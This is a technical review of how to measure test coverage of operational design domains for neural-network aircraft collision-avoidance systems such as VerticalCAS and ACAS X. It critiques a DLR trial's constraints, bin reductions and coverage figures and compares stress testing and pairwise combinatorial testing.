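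A probability model is more useful for deciding which combinations to test first than which to leave out. In established practice for collision-avoidance systems, testers put extra effort into rare encounters. They change the model so that it generates more encounters likely to end in a near mid-air collision, then weight the results to recover the true probability. Some also add encounters designed for a particular purpose. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) used encounters sampled from the radar-based model alongside a set designed to test whether a system can protect a hovering aircraft.

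### Constraints in combinatorial test tools

Software testers have dealt with forbidden combinations for decades in combinatorial testing, which covers every pair of values, or every group of three or more, instead of every full combination. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes hard constraints, which rule out combinations that prevent a test from running, from soft constraints, which rule out combinations that testers consider unnecessary. By this definition the VerticalCAS altitude limit is soft, because a simulator can place an intruder 1,000 feet above with five seconds left. The limit is still well argued, because it is derived from physics.

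The tools can store a constraint as a list of forbidden combinations or as a formula. The altitude limit can be written as one formula or as 1,156 forbidden pairs of altitude and τ bins. Long lists are slow to search, so many tools pass the formula to a solver, a program that determines whether any test can satisfy all the constraints at once. Solvers also detect implicit constraints, which follow from the stated ones. For example, if a word processor doesn't allow superscript and subscript together and requires bold text to be superscript, then bold subscript is impossible, although neither rule forbids it directly. Implicit constraints are less of a problem with a full grid, because a script can check each bin combination against every constraint.

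In a full grid, each excluded combination of bins is one fewer to cover. When testers cover only pairs of bins, however, a constraint can increase the number of tests needed, because it may forbid a test that would have covered many pairs at once.

Wu and colleagues also describe a masking effect. If a test breaks a constraint and fails to run, the valid combinations in it remain untested but may still be recorded as covered. The same error could occur in a VerticalCAS campaign if the coverage count included planned encounters that the simulator had rejected.

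### Detecting a wrong constraint

Coverage figures don't show whether a constraint is wrong, because the combinations it excludes are dropped from the list to be tested. The applicant can therefore reach 100% without testing them. Research on test tools offers limited help. Of the 129 papers that Wu and colleagues surveyed, 106 deal with generating tests that satisfy given constraints, and only a few deal with identifying or checking the constraints.

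The simplest check is to plot the excluded region for two or three parameters at a time and have experts look at it. For the altitude limit, an expert who saw that the excluded region contained an intruder at 1,000 feet with ten seconds left might ask what happens if the intruder is descending. Software can also check that the constraints don't contradict each other or make any value unusable, but a constraint that passes all these checks can still be wrong about the aircraft.

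A stronger method compares the constraints with the real system. In one approach described by Wu and colleagues, testers generate and run both permitted and forbidden combinations. Any disagreement between the constraint and the outcome points to an error in one or the other. If a constraint excludes a combination as impossible, a single reliable record of that combination in flight data refutes it. The altitude limit needs a different comparison because the states it excludes occur all the time. Engineers have to follow each encounter that passes through an excluded state and check whether it later becomes an NMAC.

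Recorded encounters rarely come that close, so engineers should also search for counterexamples in simulation. They can start encounters just outside the limit and make both aircraft manoeuvre towards each other as hard as the ODD allows, with slow overtakes, turns and errors in τ. A few such runs would reveal the weaknesses of the level-intruder limit. Finding no counterexamples would be some evidence for the constraint but would not prove it.

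Formal proof is possible when the equations of motion are simple. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) draws on an earlier proof of a safe envelope for vertical collision avoidance, written in a logic for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Such a proof has to include its assumptions explicitly, which makes it harder to overlook one, such as the assumption that the intruder flies level. But the proof cannot show that real aircraft satisfy those assumptions.

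Engineers also need to recheck constraints whenever the ODD changes. If they stored the altitude limit as a list of 1,156 forbidden pairs and later extended the ODD to climbing and descending intruders, they would have to notice that the list was now wrong. Storing the formula with the closing rate as a variable would let them recalculate the limit from the new ODD. Flight data can provide another check after the system enters service. TCAS and ACAS X transmit a report each time they issue an advisory to climb or descend, and regulators and research organisations already collect these reports. An advisory issued in an excluded state would mean that either the system had alerted needlessly or the constraint had excluded a real conflict.

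## Reducing the grid by criticality

The altitude limit removes only about a fifth of the VerticalCAS grid. To shrink it much further, engineers have to decide which conditions matter less. The DLR paper *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* bases this decision on criticality, or how much a parameter, a region of its range or a bin combination matters to safety.

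In their process, engineers use criticality in three ways. They can make bins narrower in more critical regions and wider elsewhere. They can merge several parameters into one, or drop a parameter, if the distinction doesn't affect safety. They can also exclude bin combinations that they judge harmless. If the bins in a region are too wide, the region still gets some tests. If engineers wrongly drop a parameter, the tests may use only one of its values. If they wrongly exclude a combination, it gets no tests.

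### Ways to measure criticality

The DLR researchers relied on expert judgement, which takes little effort and is available before anyone has trained a component, but experts can be wrong about where the danger lies. The researchers suggest that τ might need narrower bins at larger values, because an advisory that leaves the pilot time to react is far more useful than one issued a fraction of a second before a collision. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) searched an earlier set of VerticalCAS networks for unsafe advisories in situations where a safe one existed. About 9% of their 42,032 searches found an unsafe advisory. When the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", these errors were most common around seven seconds before closest approach. That evidence favours narrow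 bins towards the short end of the range, just before the point where no advisory can help.

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides the criticality formulas that car researchers have developed into time-based, distance-based and reachability-based metrics. Hayward introduced the best-known metric, time to collision, in 1972. Engineers calculate it from the distance and speed of an approaching object. In VerticalCAS, τ is a similar metric, and the altitude limit is a reachability-based one. These metrics describe the encounter and contain no information about the component.

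Sensitivity analysis measures how much an output changes when the inputs change. A local analysis does this around a single point, whereas a global one covers each parameter's full range. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) groups global methods into three families. Screening methods start from random points, move one parameter at a time by a fixed step, and record the change in output per unit change in the input. Variance-based methods divide the output's variance among the parameters and their interactions. Metamodel-based methods run the analysis on an approximation of the model that takes less computation.

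A common variance-based measure is the total-order Sobol' index. For an output f and a parameter x<sub>i</sub>, it is

S<sub>i</sub> = 1 − Var(E[f | all inputs except x<sub>i</sub>]) / Var(f)

E[…] is the average output over all values of x<sub>i</sub> with the other inputs fixed. If x<sub>i</sub> has no effect, this average equals the output, so the fraction is 1 and the index is 0. *Reduced-Space Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization of Process Simulation Models* (2026) describes the usual rule, which keeps parameters whose index reaches a chosen threshold and fixes the others at a nominal value.

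This rule can drop a parameter that matters only in rare encounters. Suppose vertical separation at closest approach has a standard deviation of 500 feet over all encounters. A yes-or-no parameter affects separation in only 1% of them, where it determines whether the aircraft pass 50 or 350 feet apart. If both values are equally common, the index is 0.01 × 150² / 500², or about 0.0009. A threshold of 0.01 would remove the parameter, even though it alone determines whether those encounters end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) or a safe pass. Engineers should run the analysis separately on dangerous encounters, or choose an output such as whether an NMAC occurs.

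Engineers can also measure criticality by simulating or calculating what follows from each state. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for HorizontalCAS, assuming that the system ignored an intruder until it was fairly close. They proved that, under their assumptions, an NMAC was impossible if the system began to act about 24 seconds before straight flight would bring the aircraft within 2,000 feet of each other. They could not prove this for 20 seconds. The networks' advisories about more distant intruders therefore do not affect safety, and engineers can use coarser cells for those intruders. The result applies only to those networks, so engineers would have to repeat the calculation after retraining.

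### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation seldom produces a failure in a mature system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for failures directly and reports its use on prototypes of ACAS X during development.

The simulator starts two aircraft on realistic paths, each with its own collision-avoidance system. Every second, it draws the pilots' intended manoeuvres from a statistical model of real traffic. A search algorithm controls the random numbers used for these draws. It receives a large reward if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision, and otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of what happened, so it favours failures that involve ordinary behaviour over those that need bizarre flying. The algorithm doesn't need access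 to the internals of the collision-avoidance system, so the method would also work for a neural network.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found an NMAC in 18. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to an NMAC and the search then pushed them towards one, so this proportion is not a failure rate. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to an advisory, and in several NMACs the aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay. Others involved fast turns, sudden vertical manoeuvres, or a pilot who first flew against the advisory. Most NMACs had several causes. In 100 encounters with three aircraft, the search found 25 NMACs, including some in which all three systems received conflicting coordination messages and no aircraft gained vertical separation.

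Engineers can use such results to decide where to test more closely. Pilot delay and turn rate contributed to many of the failures, but neither is among VerticalCAS's five variables, so changing the bin widths for those five would not add them to the grid. The results cannot justify leaving conditions out, because a search that ends without finding an NMAC may have missed one that was reachable.

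The team also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had an NMAC and 39 on which only TCAS did. Developers could use the same comparison after retraining a network to find conditions in which the new version is worse than the old one.

### Uniform bins and no grouping

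The DLR process sets each parameter's bin width according to its criticality. In the VerticalCAS trial, however, the researchers assumed constant criticality and gave each parameter equal-width bins. They present the trial as a demonstration of the process and leave uneven bins, based on simulations or other data, to later work.

Engineers could use finer bins where a small error matters most without enlarging the grid. The trial used 100 altitude bins of 30 feet. Using 10-foot bins within 300 feet of the ownship and 60-foot bins beyond would also take 100 bins, but with three times the resolution near the ownship. Julian and Kochenderfer used the same idea in their safety proof, dividing 6,000 feet of altitude into 380 segments that were narrowest near the ownship.

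The researchers also skipped grouping, because VerticalCAS has few parameters. For larger ODDs, they suggest combining related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. Four types and five intensities make 20 combinations, while a single severity scale might have five steps. But light rain and light freezing drizzle could then share a bin, even though only the drizzle puts ice on the wings. The researchers recommend checking a group by sensitivity analysis, or by temporarily splitting it again to see whether new dangerous behaviour appears. These checks need a component to test, or at least a good model of one, but grouping is the first step in the process.

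### Dropping the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical rate

The biggest reduction in the trial came before any constraint was applied. The researchers replaced the nine previous advisories with one bin and the 32 bins for the intruder's vertical rate with another, which cut the full grid by a factor of 288, from 55,296,000 combinations to 192,000.

They argue that the previous advisory keeps advisories consistent from one second to the next and does not describe the geometry of the encounter. But the previous advisory also selects which of the nine networks runs, so a test campaign that always started from "clear of conflict" and ran one network step per test could reach 100% coverage while running only one of the nine.

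The nine networks can differ in safety. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* reports a search for unsafe advisories across the full range of altitudes and ownship vertical rates, for intruders in level flight and τ from 6 to 40 seconds. The researchers used VerticalCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 units, larger than those that Julian and Kochenderfer proved safe. They checked eight of the nine:

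| Previous advisory | Result | Regions containing unsafe advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 |
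| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 |

The regions vary in size, so counting them does not give an error rate. But a tester who examined only the "do not climb" network would have seen none of these errors. In one example, after an advisory to climb, the next network switched to advising a descent, and an NMAC followed six seconds later.

Dropping the intruder's vertical rate causes a different problem, because the trial's ODD includes climbing and descending intruders but the simulated ones always flew level. With a single bin for the whole range, tests at zero vertical rate count as coverage of fast descents. The two networks in the table that were safe with a level intruder gave advisories leading to an NMAC once the intruder could climb or descend. An analysis of existing data would not have shown that this parameter matters. Christensen and colleagues excluded it from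 their calculation for the vertical system because it was zero in every state they had.

An applicant could legitimately fix the intruder's vertical rate by limiting the ODD to intruders in level flight. The aircraft would then need a monitor that declared VerticalCAS unavailable whenever an intruder climbed or descended, so pilots would lose it in many of the encounters where they need it.

Restoring all nine previous advisories would raise the 192,000 combinations to 1,728,000. That is many encounters to run in a flight simulator such as FlightGear, into which the DLR team has integrated its collision-avoidance software, but very few runs of a small network. Julian and Kochenderfer used a verification tool to find every advisory that each of their nine networks could issue in each of 653,600 cells, which took 5.54 hours of processor time. For *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the same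 DLR researchers kept the intruder's rate as an input and checked each of their nine networks at all 4,053,465 points of the score table.

### Excluding encounters in which the aircraft move apart

The researchers then removed every combination in which the ownship is moving away from the intruder's altitude, either descending with the intruder above or climbing with the intruder below. They call these encounters non-critical because the vertical separation is growing. The rule halves the grid, from 192,000 combinations to 96,000. Together with the altitude limit, it leaves 76,416.

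Vertical separation can be growing and still be too small when the aircraft pass. If the intruder is 50 feet above with 15 seconds left and the ownship is descending at 100 feet per minute, the aircraft will pass 75 feet apart, which is an NMAC. The system has to issue an advisory in this state, but the rule removes it from the tests. About 960 of the 96,000 excluded combinations contain states in which an NMAC will occur if neither aircraft changes its vertical rate.

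The researchers say they kept level flight, but their total implies that they removed exactly half of the vertical-rate bins at every altitude. A rate of zero has to share a bin with either slow climbs or slow descents. Depending on which, the rule excludes level flight when the intruder is below or when it is above. It can therefore exclude two level aircraft 50 feet apart, one of the most dangerous situations in the ODD.

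Both problems are easy to fix by excluding a combination only if the aircraft would pass at least 100 feet apart on their present courses. A harder problem is that a wrong advisory can turn a harmless encounter into a dangerous one. Suppose a level intruder is 400 feet above, the ownship is descending at 500 feet per minute (8.3 feet per second) and τ is 20 seconds. Without any manoeuvre, the aircraft would pass 567 feet apart. But the network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), and the pilot pulls up at a quarter of gravity (8 feet per second squared). Julian and colleagues give the height gained once the aircraft has reached the advised rate v:

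height gained = v × τ − (v − v<sub>0</sub>)² / (2a)

Here v<sub>0</sub> is the initial vertical rate and a is the acceleration. The result is 25 × 20 − 33.3² / 16, or about 431 feet. The ownship ends up about 30 feet above the intruder.

The pilot's reaction time changes which encounters are dangerous but does not remove the danger. With a five-second delay, the same climb would end about 135 feet below the intruder, and the near-collision would instead occur in encounters that begin with about 25 seconds left.

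The error does have to last to cause an NMAC. VerticalCAS issues a new advisory every second, and a pilot who needs three seconds to react to a reversal can still avoid the NMAC if the system corrects itself by about eight seconds before closest approach. The ownship is climbing within two seconds of the wrong advisory, which puts the encounter back in the part of the grid that the researchers test. But the previous advisory is now "climb", so a different network is running. Because the trial merged all nine previous advisories into one bin, full coverage would not show that anyone had tested that network in those states.

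Lee and colleagues found cases of this kind in systems without neural networks. In one simulated encounter, two descending aircraft had crossed in altitude and begun to move apart when TCAS advised them to cross again. It then reversed the advisory, they crossed a third time, and an NMAC followed. In another, two aircraft had just crossed at high vertical rates when ACAS X strengthened its earlier advisories, which brought them back together. These encounters fall outside the trial's simplified model because both aircraft were manoeuvring and the pilots responded late. They were also very unlikely, but they show that even well-tested systems can turn a diverging encounter into an NMAC.

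### Judging criticality before the component exists

The researchers describe their reduction as conservative, writing that they remove a combination only if it is provably infeasible or non-critical, so that "no safety-relevant combination is discarded". The slowly diverging encounters contradict this claim. The way the researchers applied the altitude limit also contradicts it, though on a smaller scale. Their total of 76,416 matches a count that keeps an altitude-time box only if its centre lies inside the limit, which drops 1,088 combinations that are partly inside it.

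A more basic problem is that excluding diverging encounters as harmless is circular, because it assumes that the ownship will keep moving away, which depends on the component's advice. The altitude limit avoids this problem because it allows for anything the ownship might do within its range of vertical rates. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) describes a similar limitation for cars, treating a general criticality analysis as an initial estimate of risk that the design of a particular system may change.

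One remedy is to keep the diverging combinations but test them more sparsely, as the DLR process already permits for less critical regions. Doubling the bin widths for altitude, vertical rate and τ would reduce the 96,000 diverging combinations to 12,000. The total would rise 16%, from 76,416 to about 88,000, still 54% below the original 192,000. The extra tests are worthwhile because, although wide bins could miss a small pocket of wrong advisories, they would reveal a network that often issues advisories for a descending aircraft to climb into the one above it.

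Engineers could also judge each combination by the worst advisory the component could issue there. The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) includes a comparable metric for cars, worst time to collision, which assumes that both road users move in the most dangerous way possible. For VerticalCAS, the worst advisory in a diverging encounter with the intruder above is a strong climb at 2,500 feet per minute. If the pilot follows it at once, accelerating at a third of gravity, the ownship can come within 100 feet of the intruder in about two-thirds of the diverging combinations. Keeping these would leave roughly 140,000 combinations in the grid, a reduction of about a quarter instead of 60%. The excluded combinations would be harmless whatever the network advised, as long as the intruder flew level.

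That standard may be stricter than necessary, because it assumes that the system never corrects its mistake. Julian and colleagues used a weaker one, called "safeable". An advisory is safeable if the pilot can follow it until the next advisory and still avoid an NMAC by then following the strongest available reversal or strengthening. If the system always issues a safeable advisory, it will avoid every intruder that starts in a safeable position. Engineers could therefore exclude any combination in which every possible advisory is safeable. The 400-foot example would qualify, because the system has many seconds to reverse the climb.

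This standard requires restoring the previous advisory to the grid, since the argument relies on the next network to correct the error. The argument also depends on how quickly the pilot reacts. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a three-second delay to their analysis, many NMACs became possible because the networks kept reversing their advice while the pilot was still following an older advisory. A rule against repeated reversals removed these cases, but engineers would have to include the rule in the tests, since it becomes part of the system.

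## The combined process and its trial on a collision-avoidance system

The DLR paper *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, from the computer-safety conference SAFECOMP 2026, combines grouping, constraints and binning into one process. Engineers who follow it end up with either full coverage of the reduced grid or a list of the bin combinations they still have to test. The researchers tried the process on simulation data they already had, which covered less than 3% of the reduced grid.

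### The order of the steps

The process starts from a finished ODD and a database of encounters that engineers have already run.

1. Group related parameters, if this hides no distinction that matters to safety.
2. Analyse how the remaining parameters depend on each other.
3. Write constraints that exclude impossible or non-critical combinations.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, with widths set by criticality.
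5. Count how many of the remaining bin combinations contain a test point.
6. List the empty ones, turn them into new encounters, run these, add the results to the database and return to step 5.

Grouping comes first because it changes which parameters exist. If engineers wrote a constraint on freezing drizzle and then merged precipitation type and intensity into one severity scale, the constraint would refer to a parameter that no longer existed.

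The dependency analysis comes before the constraints because it determines what kind of constraint is possible. Some relationships follow from physics, such as the link between altitude and time that underlies the VerticalCAS altitude limit, and engineers can write them as exact formulas. Others are known only from data and yield only a probability, so any exclusion based on them needs the certification authority's agreement. The researchers also warn against mistaking correlation for cause. If every night encounter in a set of records happened to involve a cargo aircraft, engineers might exclude night encounters with passenger aircraft, although nothing prevents such encounters.

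Binning follows the constraints so that the bins cover only the region that remains. With five seconds left, the altitude limit leaves about 367 feet on either side of the ownship. If 100 bins covered that range, each would be about 7 feet wide. In their trial, however, the researchers divided the full 3,000 feet into 30-foot bins and then deleted boxes, so only about 25 altitude bins remain at five seconds. Their formulas also define the reduced grid as a subset of the full one, so engineers write the constraints before binning but apply them afterwards.

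The researchers describe a loop that only adds encounters. In practice, engineers will sometimes have to revise the bins or constraints too. If two tests in one bin combination give contradictory results, the bins may be too wide. If an encounter that starts in an excluded state ends in a near mid-air collision, a constraint is wrong. Changing either the bins or the constraints alters the grid, so the engineers would have to recount the coverage of all the old tests.

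### A ratio of exactly one

The researchers accept coverage as sufficient only if

r<sub>cov</sub> = (covered bin combinations in the reduced grid) / (all bin combinations in the reduced grid) = 1

A lower threshold would let testers leave dangerous parts of the domain untested. In the VerticalCAS trial, the reduced grid has 544 combinations between seven and eight seconds before closest approach, close to where Julian and colleagues found unsafe advisories most often. These make up 0.7% of the grid, so testers could skip all of them and still report 99% coverage.

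The strict rule can also make the loop impossible to finish. The researchers keep any combination whose relevance is uncertain, so a larger grid may contain some that cannot occur, and no new encounter will fill them. Engineers then have to add a constraint to exclude them late in the campaign, when only the combinations hardest to fill remain. An assessor should look closely at these late constraints, because they might exclude combinations that are possible but hard to fill.

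The ratio describes the database, not a particular version of the component. If engineers retrain a network, the old encounters still fall in the same bin combinations, so the ratio stays at one even though nobody has tested the new network. They need to rerun every encounter before claiming the coverage again.

### Results of the trial

The researchers took 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations, each row recording the state of an encounter at one moment. *Automated Scenario Generation from Operational Design Domain Model for Testing AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) describes one of those studies, in which a program generated 1,800 near mid-air collision encounters and ran them in the FlightGear flight simulator. That study was meant to check the advisories against requirements, not to fill a grid.

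| | Before the exclusions | After the exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Bin combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Covered | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |
| Still to test | 185,545 | 74,415 |

Excluding encounters in which the aircraft move apart leaves 16 of the 32 vertical-rate bins at each altitude. The altitude limit then keeps 4,776 of the 6,000 pairs of altitude and time bins (just under 80%), so 4,776 × 16 = 76,416 grid cells remain.

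Another version of the paper reports that 2,062 of 78,688 combinations are covered. This is also 2.62%, so the difference hardly affects the interpretation. But keeping every box the altitude limit touches would leave only 77,504 combinations, so the researchers probably applied their exclusions differently in the two versions.

Coverage fell because the exclusions removed 60% of the grid but 69% of the combinations that contained data. The earlier simulations had filled 3.9% of the excluded region and only 2.6% of the region that the researchers consider relevant. The researchers point out that the exclusions still reduce the work, and the number of combinations left to test falls by 60%.

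The researchers don't report how many covered combinations each exclusion removed, but the simulated manoeuvres suggest an explanation. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude, and the ownship starts climbing at 1,500 feet per minute about 30 seconds before closest approach. It is then above the intruder and climbing, so the rule on diverging aircraft excludes the rest of the encounter. In the last eight seconds before closest approach, the ownship is also too far above the intruder for the altitude limit. The excluded states would then be the normal result of a successful advisory, and the system would spend much of its active time in them.

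### Millions of rows, few distinct encounters

The database was large enough to put ten rows in each of the 192,000 combinations, but its coverage was low because the encounters resembled each other. Taken one at a time, the parameters had data in most of their bins. The researchers' later paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, reported this using slightly different ranges. If the parameters had varied independently, data like these could have reached more than half of the combinations.

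Dividing 1.97 million rows by 6,455 covered combinations gives an average of about 300 rows each, but this is an upper limit because many rows lie outside the trial's time range, including some recorded after the aircraft had passed each other. A plot in the later paper shows about 1.1% of the rows in each second before closest approach. If that rate holds from the start of the encounters, 55 seconds before closest approach, about 1.2 million rows fall within the range, or about 180 for each covered combination.

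These rows are not 180 independent tests. If all the data came from the 1,800 encounters that Stefani and colleagues describe, each encounter would have contributed about 1,100 rows, many of them a fraction of a second apart. A 55-second encounter passes through at least 55 combinations, since each second belongs to a different time bin. Fewer than 120 such encounters could therefore have filled 6,455 combinations if no two had passed through the same one.

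Some gaps were unavoidable because the encounters began at about 55 seconds and could hardly reach the five time bins between 55 and 60 seconds. Those bins contain 8,000 combinations, about a tenth of the reduced grid.

The 3.36% figure also depends on the researchers' decision to give the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory one bin each. The same data would cover between 0.01% and 0.1% of all 55,296,000 combinations in their ODD table, depending on how many previous advisories they include.

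### What full coverage would cost

The list of empty combinations is the most useful output of the process because testers can use it to choose the states they still need to test. They need at most one state for each empty combination, whereas if they chose states at random from the reduced grid, they would need about 900,000 on average before every combination contained one.

A single encounter can cover several combinations. ACAS X updates its advisory about once a second, so one test point per second is a natural choice. With more than 26 seconds left, the altitude limit excludes nothing, and each one-second time bin contains 100 × 16 = 1,600 combinations. An encounter contributes one point to each time bin, so testers need at least 1,600 encounters. These would take about 27 hours to simulate in real time at a minute each.

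The true number would be higher, because an ownship that approaches the intruder's altitude at a constant rate leaves the reduced grid once it crosses that altitude and the aircraft start moving apart. This raises the estimate to about 2,600 encounters, or 43 hours. Either amount of testing is feasible. But if the testers restored all nine previous advisories and all 32 bins for the intruder's vertical rate, the minimum would rise to about 460,000 encounters, which would take 320 days in real time on one computer.

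The collision-avoidance system makes some combinations hard to reach. Suppose the list includes an intruder 300 to 330 feet above, an ownship climbing at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per minute, and 10 to 11 seconds left. Working backwards at a constant climb rate, testers would start the encounter with 55 seconds left and the intruder about 1,130 feet above. The aircraft are on course to pass about 120 feet apart, so VerticalCAS would probably issue an advisory well before ten seconds remained. If the simulated pilot followed it, the encounter would never reach the intended combination.

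Testers have two ways around this. They can start the encounter inside the combination, with ten seconds left, but then they must choose a plausible previous advisory. Choosing "clear of conflict" would select a network that might never be running there in flight. Alternatively, they can make the ownship ignore the advisories and record what the system issues each second. This fills many combinations in one run, but it does not show whether following any of those advisories would have kept the aircraft apart.

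Running the networks without simulating any flight takes far less computation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by the same DLR group, used this approach to check the group's networks against the whole score table. The finished system takes about 46 microseconds per point on a desktop processor, so checking all 36.5 million points takes roughly half an hour. The networks matched the table at 97.77% of the points on average, which leaves over 800,000 wrong advisories. The group stored these in a correction table that the system consults before it uses a network. This table takes up 221 MiB, compared with 1.44 MiB for the nine networks.

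The sweep cannot reveal a problem with the score table, the pilot's response or the aircraft's performance, for which testers still need simulated encounters.

### Steps that the trial left out

The researchers skipped grouping and uneven bins, and used only constraints derived from motion. Nobody has therefore tested whether the criticality-based bins find more failures than uniform ones, or whether an authority would accept a constraint based on probability. The researchers also listed the empty combinations but did not generate a new encounter from the list, so the trial does not show how many rounds the loop takes or whether it ever reaches a ratio of one.

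Most importantly, the trial did not test the process on a large ODD. The process is meant for ODDs with many parameters, where the researchers write that grouping, criticality-based reduction and statistical modelling become essential. The trial used three parameters and none of those techniques. Its grid of 192,000 combinations is small enough for a computer to list in full, so the reduction was convenient but not necessary.

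The reduction is not encouraging for larger problems. The grid shrank by a factor of about 720, from 55,296,000 combinations to 76,416, but dropping two parameters accounts for a factor of 288 and the constraints for a factor of only 2.5. To keep the grid from growing, engineers would need a new constraint that excluded 90% of the combinations every time they added a parameter with ten bins. Physics may supply such constraints for a few closely linked parameters, but rarely for rain, lighting and aircraft type.

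### Work since the trial

In their August 2026 paper on representativeness, the researchers reported no new coverage of combinations and said their most immediate next task was to treat completeness formally. They described the goal of that work as achieving the pairwise coverage in EASA's objective LM-16, not filling every combination in the reduced grid.

No one outside DLR seems to have applied the process yet. In the closest independent work, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) considers obstacle detection for automatic trains and rejects the process's stopping rule. Wiesbrock argues that a tester can draw conclusions about a neural network only from error rates, because some errors will always remain and engineers cannot repair them one by one as they would faults in code. The test set must therefore be complete and contain cases in realistic proportions.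 In one example, an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers who choose opposite mixtures of the same animals measure its accuracy at 94% and 86%, while the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany would give 90.7%.

In Wiesbrock's method, engineers specify how often each value of a parameter occurs and write formulas for the dependencies, such as that of temperature on season. An algorithm then computes the joint probabilities. Testers draw cases according to these probabilities and stop when they have enough to support a required error rate at a chosen confidence level, rather than when they have finished a fixed list. The method could also supply the DLR process with the statistical dependencies that its trial left out, although the result would depend on the formulas being right.

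The objection applies fully if an applicant calculates a success rate from tests spread evenly over a grid, but less so if engineers use the grid to search for individual errors. In a small system like VerticalCAS, they can fix those errors one at a time, as the DLR group did with its correction table. For a network that detects obstacles in camera images, nobody can list all the inputs, and it is harder to avoid relying on error rates.

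## Other ways to count coverage when the grid is too large

Each parameter added to an ODD multiplies the number of bin combinations, so engineers can test every combination only if the ODD is small or the tests are very fast. Researchers have proposed measures that require less testing, but each omits something that the full grid would count. Much of this work comes from research on conventional software, road vehicles or railways.

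### Pairwise and t-way coverage

In pairwise coverage, testers count pairs of bins from two different parameters. The pair "intruder 390 to 420 feet above, 14 to 15 seconds left" is covered if at least one test contains both, whatever the other parameters are. The general version, t-way coverage, counts groups of t bins. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

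t-way coverage = (t-way combinations that appear in the data) / (all valid t-way combinations)

When t equals the number of parameters, this is the coverage of the full grid.

VerticalCAS has 100 × 32 + 100 × 60 + 32 × 60 = 11,120 pairs of bins across altitude, the ownship's vertical rate and τ, compared with 192,000 complete combinations. Ten parameters with ten bins each form 45 pairs of parameters, and so 4,500 pairs of bins, compared with ten billion complete combinations.

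The number of tests is smaller still, because each test contains many pairs. A test with ten parameters contains 45, so 100 tests could in theory cover all 4,500. Some repetition is unavoidable, but not much. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) mentions a tool that covers every pair for twenty ten-valued parameters with 180 tests. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

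For VerticalCAS, the large numbers of bins matter more. Pairwise coverage requires at least 6,000 tests, one for each pair of altitude and τ bins. Those tests can also cover all the other pairs if testers cycle the vertical rate through its 32 bins from one test to the next. The data in the DLR trial filled 6,455 bin combinations, more than this minimum, but also fell short of pairwise coverage because they left much of the altitude-time plot empty.

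Diemert, Casey and Robertson (2023), in *Challenging Autonomy with Combinatorial Testing*, built a framework called CACTus that uses combinatorial testing. Engineers use it to model the ODD's input space and derive a manageable set of scenarios. The DLR paper *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* credits CACTus with showing that combinatorial testing and expert judgement together can reduce the parameter space, but notes that the framework does not measure how representatively the scenarios fill that space.

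### How many factors a software failure needs

Pairwise testing would be enough if no failure depended on more than two conditions at once. Kuhn and colleagues checked this against 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data, and compared the result with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs could find 97% of the flaws, and the most complex depended on four conditions. In an early web browser and server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures. No failure in any of these systems depended on more than six conditions.

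The web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls this the interaction rule. It says that covering pairs of parameters is not enough and recommends covering all groups of four to six.

In *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, Kuhn and Okun tried the approach on a conventional collision-avoidance program, a TCAS module with twelve inputs. They used 41 copies of the module with planted faults, 38 of which were distinct and caused failures. Reducing each input to a few values left 230,400 possible combinations.

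| Groups covered | Tests run | Faulty versions detected |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 156 | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All groups of 3 | 461 | 28 (74%) |
| All groups of 4 | 1,450 | 34 (89%) |
| All groups of 5 | 4,309 | 36 (95%) |
| All groups of 6 | 11,094 | 37 (97%) |

In Kuhn and Okun's study, pairwise testing missed nearly half the faults. They report 100% detection for groups of five, but that figure includes faults that only the smaller test sets had caught. A test set that covers larger groups can miss faults that a smaller set finds, because the tool fills in the remaining inputs arbitrarily and the smaller set may catch a fault by chance.

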